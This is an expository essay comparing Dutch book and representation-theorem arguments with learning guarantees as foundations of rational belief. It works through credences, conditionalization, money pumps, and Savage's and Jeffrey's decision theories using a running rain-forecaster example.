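# Dutch Books and Representation Theorems versus Learning Guarantees as Foundations of Rational Belief

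## Two standards for a representation of belief

Beliefs come in degrees. A person can be nearly certain of the date but only fairly confident of catching a train. Philosophers call these degrees credences and usually write them as numbers from 0 to 1. According to the standard theory, set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology*, credences should obey the laws of probability at any one time and change by a fixed rule in response to new evidence. Two traditions address why rational belief should take this form rather than another. One derives the form of belief from consistency. The other looks for kinds of belief that a learner with limited hypotheses and computing power can acquire from experience, with some assurance of doing well.

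The consistency tradition goes back to Frank Ramsey's "Truth and Probability" (1926). Ramsey mentions only in passing that a clever bettor could exploit anyone whose credences break the probability axioms, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* notes. Bruno de Finetti developed the subjective theory independently of Ramsey in *La prévision* (1937), and Leonard Savage's *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954) derived probabilities and utilities together from preferences. The encyclopedia's *Formal Learning Theory* traces one strand of the learning tradition to Hilary Putnam in 1963 and Mark Gold in 1967. Computer scientists later added online learning, in which a learner repeatedly predicts and then sees the outcome. Since 2016, researchers have tried to extend learning guarantees to agents that reason about mathematics, or about a world too complicated for them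 to model.

### Form and content

Consider a forecaster who makes some kind of forecast each morning about whether it will rain that day, and finds out each evening. She also bets at a window in town that buys and sells tickets paying $1 if it rains, at a price that changes from day to day.

One such forecaster can expect a wet spring and another a dry one, while both write down a single number every morning. Their beliefs differ in content but have the same form. A belief representation is the kind of mathematical object that stands for an agent's beliefs (some authors call it the type signature, a term from programming), and our forecaster has several to choose from.

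She could hold one probability distribution over all possible sequences of wet and dry days. There are four possible sequences for the next two days, and she might give wet-wet 0.4, wet-dry 0.2, dry-wet 0.1 and dry-dry 0.3. Her credence is then 0.6 in rain today and 0.5 in rain tomorrow, whether or not she ever does the addition.

She could instead hold a set of distributions, say all those in which the chance of rain each day is between 0.5 and 0.8. At the window she buys tickets for less than 50 cents and sells them for more than 80 cents. At prices in between, she need not do either.

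Or she could keep a list of prices, such as 60 cents for a ticket on rain today and 35 cents for one on a wet weekend, with no entry for anything she hasn't priced yet. She can revise the list as she trades, and the prices need not come from a probability distribution.

The last form is an estimate of each option's payoff. Buying at the window has earned her 8 cents a day on average, selling has lost her 8, and staying at home has earned nothing, so tomorrow she will buy. She could keep choosing this way without an opinion on whether it will rain.

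Some of these forms are more informative than others. If we ask her how likely it is to rain on both Saturday and Sunday, a single distribution gives a number, a set of distributions gives a range, a price list gives an answer only if it includes that ticket, and the payoff estimates give no answer. The forms also differ in how much they have to specify. A distribution over thirty days of weather must cover more than a billion sequences of wet and dry days, either by a formula or one at a time, while the payoff estimates are just three numbers.

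### Credences, priors and conditionalization

Most of the vocabulary of the subject belongs to the single distribution. Write Cr(A) for an agent's credence in a proposition A. Credences obey the probability axioms if they meet three conditions:

- Cr(A) is never negative. The forecaster can't be −0.1 confident of rain.
- A proposition that holds in every possibility gets credence 1. "It rains today or it doesn't" is one.
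- If A and B cannot both be true, then Cr(A or B) = Cr(A) + Cr(B). Wet-wet at 0.4 and wet-dry at 0.2 make rain today 0.6.

The third condition is finite additivity. Applied repeatedly, it covers any finite number of incompatible propositions. Many mathematicians and statisticians use a stronger axiom, countable additivity, which extends the sum to infinitely many. De Finetti objected to it with the example of a fair lottery that has one ticket for every whole number. Any positive credence would add up to more than 1 over enough tickets, so each ticket must get credence 0. But some ticket is certain to win, so countable additivity would require these zeros to sum to 1, which they don't. Others defend the stronger axiom with a betting argument that needs infinitely many bets.

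A prior is the set of credences that an agent holds before the evidence comes in, such as the forecaster's four numbers for the two days. Conditionalization is the usual rule for changing them. On learning E, she replaces her credence in each proposition X with her old credence in X given E:

new Cr(X) = Cr(X and E) / Cr(E)

Suppose it rains today. She sets her credence in the two sequences that start dry to zero and scales up the other two by a common factor so that they sum to 1. Wet-wet goes from 0.4 to about 0.67 and wet-dry from 0.2 to about 0.33, so her credence in rain tomorrow rises from 0.5 to about 0.67. Wet-wet is still twice as likely as wet-dry. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats this preservation of ratios as the essence of the rule. Today's rain fits both sequences equally well, so it gives her no reason to shift credence from one to the other.

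### Consistency

The first standard is consistency. A belief representation meets it if the agent's beliefs fit with one another and with her preferences. Suppose the forecaster has credence 0.75 in rain and 0.30 in a dry day, and values a ticket that pays $1 if an event happens at $1 times her credence in that event. She will pay 75 cents for a ticket on rain and 30 cents for a ticket on a dry day, which is $1.05 for a pair that always pays exactly $1. De Finetti called credences incoherent if they allow a set of bets that guarantees a loss, as these do, and coherent if they do not. Preferences can also conflict. If she would rather receive $1 if it rains than $1 if it is dry, she must think rain is more likely. If she would also rather receive $10 if it is dry than $10 if it rains, she must think rain is less likely. No credence in rain fits both preferences. In his 1929 note *Probability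 and Partial Belief*, Ramsey came to interpret probability itself as what consistency requires of people who act to maximize expected utility (the value of the possible outcomes, each weighted by its credence). Neither test depends on what the weather turns out to be, so she could fail either one on her first morning.

Consistency alone doesn't quite settle the matter in favour of the single distribution. The betting argument, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents it, also assumes that the agent will take either side of a bet at the price that matches her credence. Without that assumption, other forms of belief can be consistent too. De Finetti himself allowed an agent to have no betting disposition at all towards some propositions, so a price list with gaps is coherent as long as she could fill the gaps without breaking the axioms. The forecaster with a set of distributions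 pays at most 50 cents for a ticket on rain and at most 20 cents for a ticket on a dry day. These prices don't expose her to a sure loss, since the two tickets together cost her at most 70 cents and pay a dollar. How much consistency restricts the form of a belief therefore depends on how many bets a rational agent is required to be ready to make.

### Learning

The second standard is learnability. A representation meets it if an agent could learn useful beliefs of that form from experience. A learning guarantee would show this. Such a guarantee is a theorem that bounds how badly a learner does, or establishes what it converges to, over a stated range of environments. Vanessa Kosoy, commenting on Finnveden's *Formalising decision theory is hard* (2019), makes the stronger claim that a world model's type signature is meaningful only together with an algorithm for learning models of that type.

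The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the standard with an ornithologist who examines ravens one by one and wants to know whether all of them are black. A bold ornithologist conjectures that they are as soon as she has seen one black raven, and gives the conjecture up only if a raven of another colour appears. A sceptical one never goes beyond what her observations entail. If a white raven exists among those to be examined, both end with the right answer. If every raven is black, the bold ornithologist is right from the start and the sceptic never answers the question at all. So the bold method settles on the truth whatever the ravens turn out to be like, and the sceptical method does not. The sceptic hasn't contradicted herself or the evidence anywhere, and the argument against her makes no appeal to the uniformity of nature. Her method just doesn't get her where she wanted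 to go. (The bold ornithologist pays a price as well: if she is right that all ravens are black, she may never be in a position to be certain of it.)

"Whatever the ravens turn out to be like" assumes a range of possibilities, and Nelson Goodman's riddle shows why the range matters. An emerald is grue if someone examines it before a certain date and it is green, or if nobody does and it is blue. Every green emerald examined before that date supports both "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue". Suppose the only possibilities are that all emeralds are green, or that all are grue for some date or other. Someone who conjectures "green" until a blue emerald appears, and then switches to grue with the date on which it appeared, ends up right in every case. Someone who keeps predicting that the emeralds examined will soon be blue never settles on "green", even if all emeralds are green.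 With other sets of possibilities, though, the same kind of analysis can favour projecting grue.

Every learning guarantee depends on such a range of possibilities, called the hypothesis class. It is the set of descriptions of the environment that the learner can consider. Our forecaster might consider only two. In both, each day's weather is independent of the others, but the chance of a wet day is 0.7 in one and 0.4 in the other. A learning problem is realizable if the class contains the true environment, and unrealizable otherwise. Hers would be realizable if each day really were wet with a chance of 0.7, independently of the others. It would be unrealizable if the weather repeated a cycle of seven wet days and three dry ones, as it would be with almost any real weather.

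With no true hypothesis in the class, she cannot converge on one, so guarantees usually concern her regret instead. Regret is how much less the learner earned than a stated standard of comparison would have earned. If the standard is the policy of buying a ticket every day, and that policy would have made $55 over a season in which she made $40, her regret is $15. Typically, the guarantee is that her average regret per day shrinks towards zero as the number of days grows. She might still lose money if the comparison policy loses money too.

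### Where the standards agree, and where they part

A single agent can meet both standards. Suppose the forecaster starts with a prior of one half on each of her two hypotheses, so her first forecast is 0.55. After ten days, seven of them wet, conditionalization has raised her credence in the 0.7 hypothesis to about 0.86 and her forecast to about 0.66. After a hundred days, seventy of them wet, the odds on that hypothesis are nearly a hundred million to one, and she has been coherent throughout. In general, if an agent's prior gives a hypothesis positive weight w, her credence in any sequence of weather is at least w times its probability under that hypothesis, so she never rules out anything the hypothesis allows. David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved in 1962 that her forecasts then converge, with probability 1, to those of that hypothesis if it is true. Sterkenburg (2016), in *Putnam's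 Diagonal Argument and the Impossibility of a Universal Learning Machine*, uses this step to show that one idealized predictor converges on every hypothesis whose probabilities a computer could calculate, although no computer could run the predictor itself. Many working learning algorithms are also Bayesian, in that they start with a prior over hypotheses and conditionalize on the data.

A forecaster can be coherent without learning from experience. If she gives the same credence to every sequence of wet and dry days of a given length, she is coherent, but after a hundred wet days in a row she still gives rain tomorrow a credence of 0.5. Subjective Bayesians accept any coherent prior, so they have no rule against hers. Frequentist statisticians would rather judge a method by its reliability, meaning a low objective chance of error. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they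 would like Bayesians to take reliability as seriously as coherence.

A more reasonable prior can also fail. If the forecaster with two hypotheses faces the weather that repeats seven wet days and three dry, she will settle on a forecast of 0.7 and give it every morning, even on dry days, although anyone who noticed the cycle could do better. Her beliefs remain coherent throughout, but conditionalization can't correct the forecast, because it only rescales credences and a hypothesis that starts at zero stays there.

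Some methods learn without having the form that the axioms describe. The bold ornithologist has only a conjecture that she keeps or drops, with no credences, and she is guaranteed to end up right.

Suppose the forecaster bets on whether the ten-billionth digit of π is even instead of on the weather. If the second axiom covers every necessary truth, her only coherent credence is 1 if the digit is even and 0 if it is odd, even though she has not calculated the digit and may be unable to. Any credence in between exposes her to a sure loss against someone who has calculated it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a credence of 0.5, or no particular credence, as more reasonable than full confidence in cases like this, where an agent has no idea whether a sentence is a logical truth.

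## Dutch books and money pumps, from sure loss to probabilities

Dutch book arguments involve treating an agent's credences as betting prices and looking for bets at those prices that lose her money whatever happens. Hájek's handbook chapter *Dutch Book Arguments* (2008) follows a proposal of de Finetti's and presents this as a game between an Agent and a Dutchman. The Agent first announces a number for each possibility. The Dutchman, who wins whatever she loses, sees her numbers and then picks the stakes, which are positive where she has to buy a bet and negative where she has to sell one.

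The forecaster, now in the role of the Agent, has credence 0.6 in rain and 0.5 in no rain. If her credences set her prices, she will buy or sell a ticket that pays $1 if it rains for 60 cents, and one that pays $1 if it doesn't for 50 cents. The Dutchman sells her one of each.

| | It rains | It stays dry |
|---|---|---|
| Ticket on rain, bought for 60 cents | +40 cents | −60 cents |
| Ticket on no rain, bought for 50 cents | −50 cents | +50 cents |
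| Total | −10 cents | −10 cents |

With stakes a thousand times larger, she loses $100. If her credences were 0.4 and 0.5 instead, the Dutchman would buy both tickets from her for 90 cents and collect a dollar. He can guarantee a profit unless her two credences sum to exactly 1.

The other violations lead to a sure loss in much the same way. Someone with a negative credence will pay someone else to take a ticket that can only cost her more. Someone with credence below 1 in a certainty will sell, for less than a dollar, a ticket that is certain to pay a dollar. For additivity in general, suppose the forecaster has credence 0.4 in wet-wet and 0.2 in wet-dry, but only 0.5 in rain today. The Dutchman sells her the first two tickets for a total of 60 cents and buys a ticket on rain today from her for 50 cents. The rain ticket pays exactly when one of the other two does, so the payouts cancel and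 she loses 10 cents.

### De Finetti's theorem

Let an agent have credences q₁ to qₙ in n propositions, and let the stakes be s₁ to sₙ. For each possible case w, let vᵢ(w) be 1 if proposition i is true in that case and 0 if it is false. Her net gain is then

G(w) = s₁(v₁(w) − q₁) + … + sₙ(vₙ(w) − qₙ)

De Finetti proved that if an agent's credences violate the probability axioms, some choice of stakes makes her net gain G(w) negative in every possible case. John Kemeny and R. Sherman Lehman independently proved the converse in 1955: if her credences obey the axioms, no finite set of stakes does this. The argument needs both results, because if everybody were open to a sure loss, the threat of one would be no reason to obey the axioms. Hájek compares this with warning people that they will eventually die if they break some rule, which is also true of people who keep it.

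A graph shows why both halves hold, with the forecaster's credence in rain on one axis and her credence in no rain on the other. A rainy day is the point (1, 0) and a dry day is the point (0, 1). Coherent credences are weighted averages of these two points, so they lie on the straight segment between them. Her credences, (0.6, 0.5), lie off it. Whenever a point lies outside a closed convex shape (one without dents or holes), a straight line can pass between the point and the shape. With more propositions, the line becomes a plane or its higher-dimensional counterpart, called a separating hyperplane. The direction at right angles to it gives the Dutchman's stakes. Here that direction is an equal step along both axes, so he sells her the same number of each ticket. The coordinates of each possible day sum to 1, while her prices sum to 1.10, so she loses 10 cents on either day.

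If her credences lie on the segment, they are an average of the possible cases, weighted by probabilities. Her net gain across those cases, averaged with the same weights, is zero for any stakes. Numbers that average to zero can't all be negative, so there is no Dutch book.

### From credences to bets

Nobody disputes the theorem. The difficulty is in getting from credences to the bets that it needs.

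The usual reason for saying that someone with credence 0.6 in rain should think 60 cents a fair price for the ticket is that the bet then has an expected value of zero, since 0.6 times the 40 cents she might win equals 0.4 times the 60 cents she might lose. Brian Hedden (2013), as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports, pointed out that this calculation assumes that credences in a proposition and its negation sum to 1, which is a good part of what the argument sets out to prove. The forecaster's credence in a dry day is 0.5, so by her own credences buying at 60 cents has an expected value of −6 cents, and she turns the bet down. Her break-even prices are about 55 cents for rain and 45 for no rain. These add up to a dollar, so the Dutch book no longer works, although her credences are as incoherent as before.

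The Dutchman also needs her to take both bets. Once she has bought the rain ticket, she can see that buying the second would turn a gamble into a certain loss of 10 cents. An incoherent agent who cares about the total has no clear reason to make every transaction, as Schwarz observes in *Spelling out a Dutch Book argument* (2018). The assumption that she will take them all rests on the package principle, that a set of bets is worth the sum of what each is worth alone. This principle often fails for money. In the encyclopedia's example, a man with $4 needs $2 for the bus. He might risk $2 on either of two bets, but not $4 on both, because he would have to walk home if he lost both.

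Defenders can let the bets pay in units of utility, which measure how much the outcomes matter to the bettor. This solves the bus fare problem. But utility is usually defined by a representation theorem, which derives credences and utilities together from preferences, and Hájek notes that such a theorem is already an argument for the probability axioms, without a Dutch book. Using utility also doesn't help if placing one bet affects another. In Hájek's example, he is confident that his wife is in a good mood, but becomes less confident once he has bet on an election, because she hates his betting on politics. A bettor facing someone who predicts her bets has a more severe version of the same problem.

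A bookie who has seen tomorrow's weather can take money from anyone, coherent or not, so losing to him is no sign of a fault. The definition of a Dutch book excludes this case because it requires a loss whatever happens. If the bookie knows that it will rain, he can sell the forecaster tickets that pay only if it stays dry, but those tickets would have won in dry weather. The Dutchman in the example needs to know only her two numbers, and he could even offer the same bets by accident without knowing them.

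The bookie's knowledge matters more when the loss is certain but the agent can't tell that it is, as with the digit of π. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Richard Pettigrew therefore counts a loss as sure only if it occurs in every case consistent with what the agent knows. Some theories of mathematical belief go further and limit the bookie to efficient computation.

### When buying and selling prices differ

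The Dutchman can choose positive or negative stakes only because the forecaster has to buy and sell at the same price. Real bettors often buy and sell tickets at different prices, and can have good reasons to. For example, a seller gets the money now and may pay out later, while a buyer has to wait for any winnings.

Cedric Smith (1961) and Peter Walley (1991) showed what avoiding sure loss requires without that assumption. For each ticket, the agent names the highest price at which she will buy and the lowest at which she will sell. Her prices avoid sure loss exactly when there is at least one probability distribution under which every ticket's expected value is no lower than her buying price and no higher than her selling price. In general, many distributions meet this condition, and together they form a closed convex set, called a credal set when it represents one state of belief. The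 proof again uses a separating hyperplane to show that if no distribution fits her prices, some combination of tickets at those prices loses in every case.

The forecaster who buys rain tickets at up to 50 cents and sells them from 80 can't be made to lose for certain on rain tickets alone. For that, she would have to buy at a higher price than she sells, say at 60 and 55. Walley also required coherence, which is stronger than avoiding sure loss. Suppose the forecaster will pay 50 cents for a ticket on rain on Saturday but only 40 for a ticket on rain at any time that weekend. These prices don't expose her to a sure loss, but the weekend ticket pays whenever the Saturday ticket does, so coherence requires her to raise her weekend price to at least 50 cents.

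If she must have one price for each ticket, at which she would either buy or sell it, the credal set shrinks to a single distribution. So the standard theory's precision comes from requiring this two-sided price, not from banning sure losses.

Adam Elga (2010) defended precision on other grounds, using a series of bets that together guarantee a gain. If the forecaster is offered a rain ticket for 55 cents and then a dry-day ticket for 40, she may turn down both, because both prices fall in her gap. She would then have passed up a certain dollar for 95 cents. Elga argued that a rational agent would take at least one of the bets, and that no satisfactory decision rule for imprecise credences requires her to. This is a serious problem for imprecise credences, but it establishes the need for a single distribution only if missing a sure gain is the same kind of mistake as accepting a sure loss.

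### Bets over time

David Lewis extended the argument from credences at one time to conditionalization. Paul Teller first published the result in 1973, giving Lewis the credit. Go back to the forecaster's credences over two days, with 0.4 in wet-wet and 0.6 in rain today. If today turns out wet, conditionalization would take her to two thirds for rain tomorrow. Suppose she plans to move to 0.5 instead. This morning the bookie sells her three tickets, each at a price that is fair by her present credences:

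- a ticket that pays $30 if both days are wet, for $12;
- a ticket that pays $20 if today is dry, for $8;
- a ticket that pays $5 if today is wet, for $3.

She has paid $23. If today is dry, she receives $20 and is $3 down. If today is wet, she receives $5, and her first ticket now pays $30 if it rains tomorrow. At her new credence that ticket is worth $15, so the bookie buys it back for $15. She has again received $20 in total and is $3 down, whether or not it rains tomorrow. Together, the first two tickets are a bet on rain tomorrow that costs $20 and is refunded if today is dry. If today is wet, the bookie buys that bet back for less than she paid, and the third ticket makes her loss the same on wet and dry days. If she planned to move above two thirds, he would reverse the bets. Brian Skyrms proved the converse in 1987, showing that an agent who conditionalizes is safe from such schemes.

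Fewer philosophers accept this argument than accept the one for credences at a single time. One reason is that the bookie can plan his bets only if she already has a rule for updating her credences. If she has no rule and just finds herself at 0.5 tomorrow morning, he cannot know this morning which tickets to sell. Bas van Fraassen concluded that the argument tells against adopting a rival rule in advance but does not show that she must conditionalize. Hájek replies that a bookie could still hit on the right bets by luck. David Christensen doubts that the loss shows a fault. A husband and wife who disagree can jointly lose money to a bookie without either being irrational, and he thinks the same may be true of one person at two times.

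The scheme also requires that the pieces of evidence she might have learned exclude one another. Dmitri Gallow (2019) showed that conditionalizers can lose for certain when the pieces overlap. For example, the forecaster knows that at least one day of a past weekend was wet and gives equal credence to Saturday only, Sunday only and both, so a ticket on "both wet" is worth 33 cents to her. A friend is about to tell her of one day that was wet. If she conditionalizes only on that day's having been wet, her credence that both were wet rises to 0.5 whichever day the friend names. A bookie can buy the ticket from her for 33 cents before the friend speaks and sell it back to her for 50 cents afterwards.

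The method also seems to prove too much. In 1984 van Fraassen used it to defend a principle he called Reflection, which says that an agent should have credence r in something now, on the supposition that she will later have credence r in it. Christensen's counterexample is a man who has just taken a drug that will convince him in an hour that he can fly. He should not defer to his later self, but a bookie has a scheme of bets against him if he doesn't. Rescorla, in *Reflecting on Diachronic Dutch Books*, distinguishes the argument for Reflection from the one for conditionalization. In van Fraassen's scheme, the bookie makes his last bet only if the agent's later credence is exactly r, so he must know her credence without error. If he gets it wrong, he may leave out that bet, and she can come out ahead. The scheme against someone who follows a rival to conditionalization doesn't require this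 assumption. Rescorla leaves open whether the argument for conditionalization succeeds.

### Money pumps

Money pumps test preferences in a similar way. Gustafsson, in *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), imagines a job candidate in 1955 and three contracts: a full professorship at $5,000 (A), an associate professorship at $5,500 (B) and an assistant professorship at $6,000 (C). The candidate prefers A to B and B to C, because the more prestigious title is worth a slightly lower salary, but prefers C to A because C pays much more. The dean offers A, then accepts $20 to replace it with C, another $20 to replace C with B, and another $20 to replace B with A. The candidate ends up with A again, $60 poorer.

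A candidate with foresight would make the first trade, refuse the second and keep C, so the pump would fail. The candidate can predict that after swapping C for B, they would pay to get A back. Accepting the second trade therefore means ending up with A and less money, and the candidate prefers C to that. An exploiter who hid the later offers could still make money, but the candidate would then lose because the exploiter knew more.

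Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020), in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, got round this by changing the order of the offers and announcing all of them beforehand. The candidate again starts with A, and accepting any offer ends the trading. The offers are:

1. pay a small sum and keep A;
2. swap A for B;
3. swap A for C.

At the third offer the candidate would take C. The second offer is therefore a choice between B and C, and the candidate would take B. That makes the first offer a choice between B and A with a small payment. The candidate prefers A to B by enough to cover the payment, so he or she pays at once to keep A, which had been free. Here foresight causes the loss. A longer version with one-cent steps takes more than a million dollars from the candidate, so long as one cent never changes any of the preferences.

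A critic may object that paying was rational, because the candidate had no way to make sure of keeping A for free. Gustafsson agrees, but he criticizes the candidate's own cyclic preferences, which are the reason the candidate cannot count on turning down the later offers.

Gustafsson uses money pumps like this one to defend the axioms of expected utility theory. He thinks they succeed for completeness (the agent can rank any two options), transitivity and independence (replacing one prize in a gamble with a better one improves the gamble). For the fourth axiom, continuity, he finds only something close to a money pump. His options are probability distributions over outcomes, so his arguments concern how to choose when the agent already has probabilities. Deriving those probabilities from preferences takes a further theorem.

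### Whether the fault is in the beliefs

A bookie who could sell the forecaster both tickets for $1.10 could also buy them from her for $1.10. She would then owe a dollar and make a sure 10 cents. Hájek calls this a Czech book. If incoherent agents are exactly those who face a sure loss at their own prices, they are also exactly those who face a sure gain, and it is hard to see why the loss should matter more than the gain. Hájek's reply, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is to let agents accept bets that are better than fair as well as fair ones. A coherent forecaster with credences 0.6 and 0.4 will then pay 50 cents and 30 cents for the two tickets and make a sure 20 cents. Under this rule any agent can make a sure gain, but only incoherent agents face a sure loss.

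That restores the asymmetry, but most people never meet a bookie of either kind, and those who do can decline to bet. Christensen, in *Dutch-Book Arguments Depragmatized* (1996), concludes that the argument does not depend on anyone actually losing money. On his reading, a credence of two thirds "sanctions as fair" a bet at two to one, other things being equal, whether or not the agent would take it. If her beliefs sanction a set of odds that anyone could show in advance to guarantee a loss, something is wrong with the odds, and so with the beliefs. He imagines agents who have beliefs but no preferences. If they thought P more likely than "P or Q", something would surely be wrong with them, and it could not be their preferences. Christensen later restricted the argument to agents who value only money, and every dollar equally. The encyclopedia objects that this shows a defect in the combination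 of such beliefs and such preferences, not in the beliefs alone.

In *Dutch Books, Money Pumps, and 'By Their Fruits' Reasoning*, Pettigrew (2019) argues that no link between credences and bets can support the Dutch book argument. If credences only make the bets very likely, an incoherent agent may almost never accept every bet in the book. He imagines credences of 1/1,001 in each of 1,000 exclusive possibilities, one of which must be true. If each credence has a 99% chance of producing its bet, all the bets go through about once in 23,000 tries. If credences rationally require the bets, the argument undermines itself, because an agent with irrational credences should fix them rather than bet on them. A weaker link, on which each credence gives some reason to bet, is closer to Christensen's. Pettigrew compares it with believing that a car is two years old, which is a reason to pay £5,000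 for it, and that it has done 200,000 miles, which is a reason to sell it for £500. Acting on each belief separately would lose £4,500, yet neither belief is at fault. The comparison isn't quite fair, because a two-year-old car with 200,000 miles on it has a sensible price, but no pair of prices can match the forecaster's 0.6 and 0.5 and avoid a sure loss.

De Finetti also found an argument that doesn't use bets, and in 1998 James Joyce developed it into a defence of the probability axioms as a condition on accurate belief. The score for a set of credences is the sum of their squared distances from the truth, where the truth is 1 for what happens and 0 for what doesn't, and lower scores are better. The forecaster's 0.6 and 0.5 score 0.41 if it rains and 0.61 if it doesn't. Credences of 0.55 and 0.45 score 0.405 and 0.605, so they are closer to the truth in either case. Every incoherent set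 of credences has a coherent alternative that is closer to the truth in every case, while no coherent set has any alternative that is. The forecaster can work this out before she looks at the sky, so this is still an argument from consistency. It depends on how distance is measured. If the distances aren't squared, the two scores for any pair of credences between 0 and 1 in rain and no rain add up to 2, so no pair can score better than another in both cases. Joyce therefore has to defend conditions on the measure that rule out unsquared distance.

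## Savage and Jeffrey, from preferences to probabilities

Gustafsson's money pumps take the agent's probabilities as given. Representation theorems for subjective probability derive them, along with her utilities, from her preferences alone.

Ramsey derived the utilities first. Suppose the forecaster's utilities for a bad, a fair and a good holiday are 0, 6 and 10. She is indifferent between a fair holiday for certain and a gamble that gives her the good one if it rains tomorrow and the bad one if it doesn't. If she maximizes expected utility, her credence in rain must be 0.6. Neth (2023), in *Better Foundations for Subjective Probability*, objects that this method needs outcomes of finely graded value, although someone who distinguished only good outcomes from bad ones could surely have credences. Savage instead derived the credences first.

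### States, outcomes and acts

Savage described decisions in terms of states, outcomes and acts. States are ways the world might be, apart from what the agent does. Outcomes are whatever might happen to her that she cares about. An act is a function that assigns an outcome to each state. Buying a ticket on rain for 50 cents, for example, is the act that gains her 50 cents in every wet state and loses her 50 in every dry one. Her preferences rank these acts, and Savage's main axioms restrict the ranking in four ways:

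- Ordering: she can compare any two acts, and her preferences are transitive.
- The sure-thing principle: if two acts have the same outcomes in some of the states, her preference between them depends only on the other states.
- State-independence: if she prefers one outcome to another, she prefers it whichever states she would get it in. Nor does the size of a prize affect which event she would rather bet on.
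- Fine divisibility: if she prefers one act to another, she can divide the states into finitely many events so small that changing an outcome on any one of them would not reverse the preference.

He also assumed that she is not indifferent between all outcomes, and added a technical axiom for acts with infinitely many of them.

The sure-thing principle is the most disputed of these. The economist Maurice Allais published the standard counterexample in 1953. Imagine a draw from a hundred numbered tickets and four options:

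| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| B | nothing | $5 million | $1 million |
| C | $1 million | $1 million | nothing |
| D | nothing | $5 million | nothing |

Many people prefer A to B, because A is certain, and D to C, because the chances are nearly the same and the prize is much bigger. Within each pair, the options differ only on the first eleven tickets, where A pays the same as C and B pays the same as D. By the sure-thing principle, anyone who prefers A to B must therefore prefer C to D. Theorists who weaken the principle get other kinds of representation, including one in which the agent has a set of probability distributions and judges each act by its lowest expected utility across the set.

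### From bets to numbers

Suppose the forecaster would rather have $10 if it rains tomorrow than $10 if her train is late. Savage took this to mean that she thinks rain is more likely than a late train. Given his axioms, ranking events this way is complete and transitive, and it puts every event somewhere between the impossible and the certain. The ranking is also additive in a qualitative sense. For example, if she thinks a marble from an urn is more likely to be red than black, she also thinks "red or yellow" is more likely than "black or yellow".

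De Finetti had stated these conditions in 1931. In 1959, Kraft, Pratt and Seidenberg found that some rankings of finitely many events meet all of them, yet no probability function fits those rankings.

Fine divisibility closes the gap, and Savage argues for it with a coin. If the forecaster thinks rain more likely than a late train, she could toss a coin enough times that she would still think rain more likely than "a late train or this particular sequence of heads and tails", whichever sequence she picked. The coin needn't be fair. Fine divisibility implies, though the proof takes some work, that for every whole number n she can divide the possibilities into n events that she considers equally likely.

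These events work like the marks on a ruler. Suppose she does regard some coin as fair. Four tosses have sixteen possible sequences, and she thinks rain more likely than any nine of them together but less likely than any ten. Her credence in rain is therefore between 9/16 and 10/16, or 0.5625 and 0.625. Ten tosses have 1,024 sequences. If rain falls between 614 and 615 of those, her credence is 0.60 to two decimal places. In general, let k(X, n) be the largest number of the n events that together are no more likely than X. Then

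P(X) = the limit of k(X, n)/n as n grows

This P is finitely additive, and no other probability function agrees with her ranking of events. (An extra axiom based on work by Villegas makes P countably additive.) There must be infinitely many states, since with finitely many there would be a least likely possible event that couldn't be divided into less likely possible events.

Once she has credences, each act amounts to a lottery over outcomes, and the rest of the proof finds utilities u to go with them. She prefers one act to another exactly when its expected utility is higher, where the expected utility of an act with outcomes o₁ to oₙ on events E₁ to Eₙ is

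P(E₁)u(o₁) + … + P(Eₙ)u(oₙ)

The utilities are unique apart from the choice of a zero and a unit, like a temperature scale.

### Impossible acts and the value of a dollar

The construction compares bets on every event with the same two prizes, so it must be possible to attach either prize to any state. To rank the prizes themselves, Savage compared constant acts, which have the same outcome in every state. Many of these acts are impossible. Elliott (2017), in *Probabilism, Representation Theorems, and Whether Deliberation Crowds Out Prediction*, points out that on any workable conception of an outcome, some outcomes are incompatible with some states. If one outcome is a dry walk home without an umbrella, the forecaster must have preferences about an act that gives her that walk even in states where it pours all evening. She can perhaps imagine the act and say whether she would like it, but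 she could never choose it, which is awkward for Savage because he explained preference as what a person would choose if she had to.

A different problem affects the uniqueness of P. Suppose we infer from the forecaster's bets that her credence in rain is 0.6, assuming that a dollar is worth one unit of utility in any weather. Her preferences fit equally well with a credence of 0.5 if a dollar is worth 1.2 units on a wet day, perhaps because she needs a taxi, and 0.8 on a dry one. A dollar if it rains then contributes 0.5 × 1.2 = 0.6 to her expected utility, and a dollar if it's dry contributes 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. Every act has the same expected utility under both descriptions, so her choices can't be evidence for one over the other.

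Savage's state-independence axiom doesn't decide between the two descriptions, because on both she prefers more money to less whatever the weather. His theorem gives 0.6 because it considers only utilities that are the same in every state. Meacham and Weisberg note in *Rejecting Representationalism* that any argument that people ought to be as the theorem represents them would also imply that they ought to value each outcome the same in every state.

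An obvious remedy is to describe outcomes more fully, so that "a dollar on a wet day" and "a dollar on a dry day" are different prizes. Bradley (2015), in *Decision Theory with a Human Face*, illustrates why this is hard with the example of someone deciding whether to buy health insurance. Money may be worth more or less to her when she is ill. The theorem requires that she could get the same outcome in sickness and in health, which is impossible if the outcome includes her state of health. If the outcome leaves out her health, she has to specify everything that makes money more or less useful to a sick person, such as help from friends and public services, until the outcome's value no longer varies with her health. Savage's states must also be independent of her choice, but people with insurance may take less care of their health. Bradley concludes that Savage's theory is poorly suited to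 agents like us, whose descriptions of states and outcomes are always coarse.

### Jeffrey's propositions

Richard Jeffrey avoided these demands by treating states, outcomes and acts all as propositions, rather than as different kinds of thing. The agent has a credence in each proposition and a desirability for each. Rain may be a state to a farmer and, in Bradley's example, an outcome to a shaman who thinks his dance can cause it. "The forecaster buys a ticket today" is also a proposition, so the forecaster can have a credence in it.

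The desirability of a proposition is how good she would expect things to be if it were true. If A and B cannot both be true, and at least one has positive probability, then

D(A or B) = [P(A)D(A) + P(B)D(B)] / [P(A) + P(B)]

Suppose she has credence 0.3 that she will buy a ticket and win 50 cents, and 0.2 that she will buy one and lose 50 cents. By this averaging formula, the desirability of buying is (0.3 × 50 − 0.2 × 50)/0.5, or 10 cents. If buying a ticket made rain more likely, her credences in these two propositions would already reflect that, so the formula doesn't require states that are independent of what she does.

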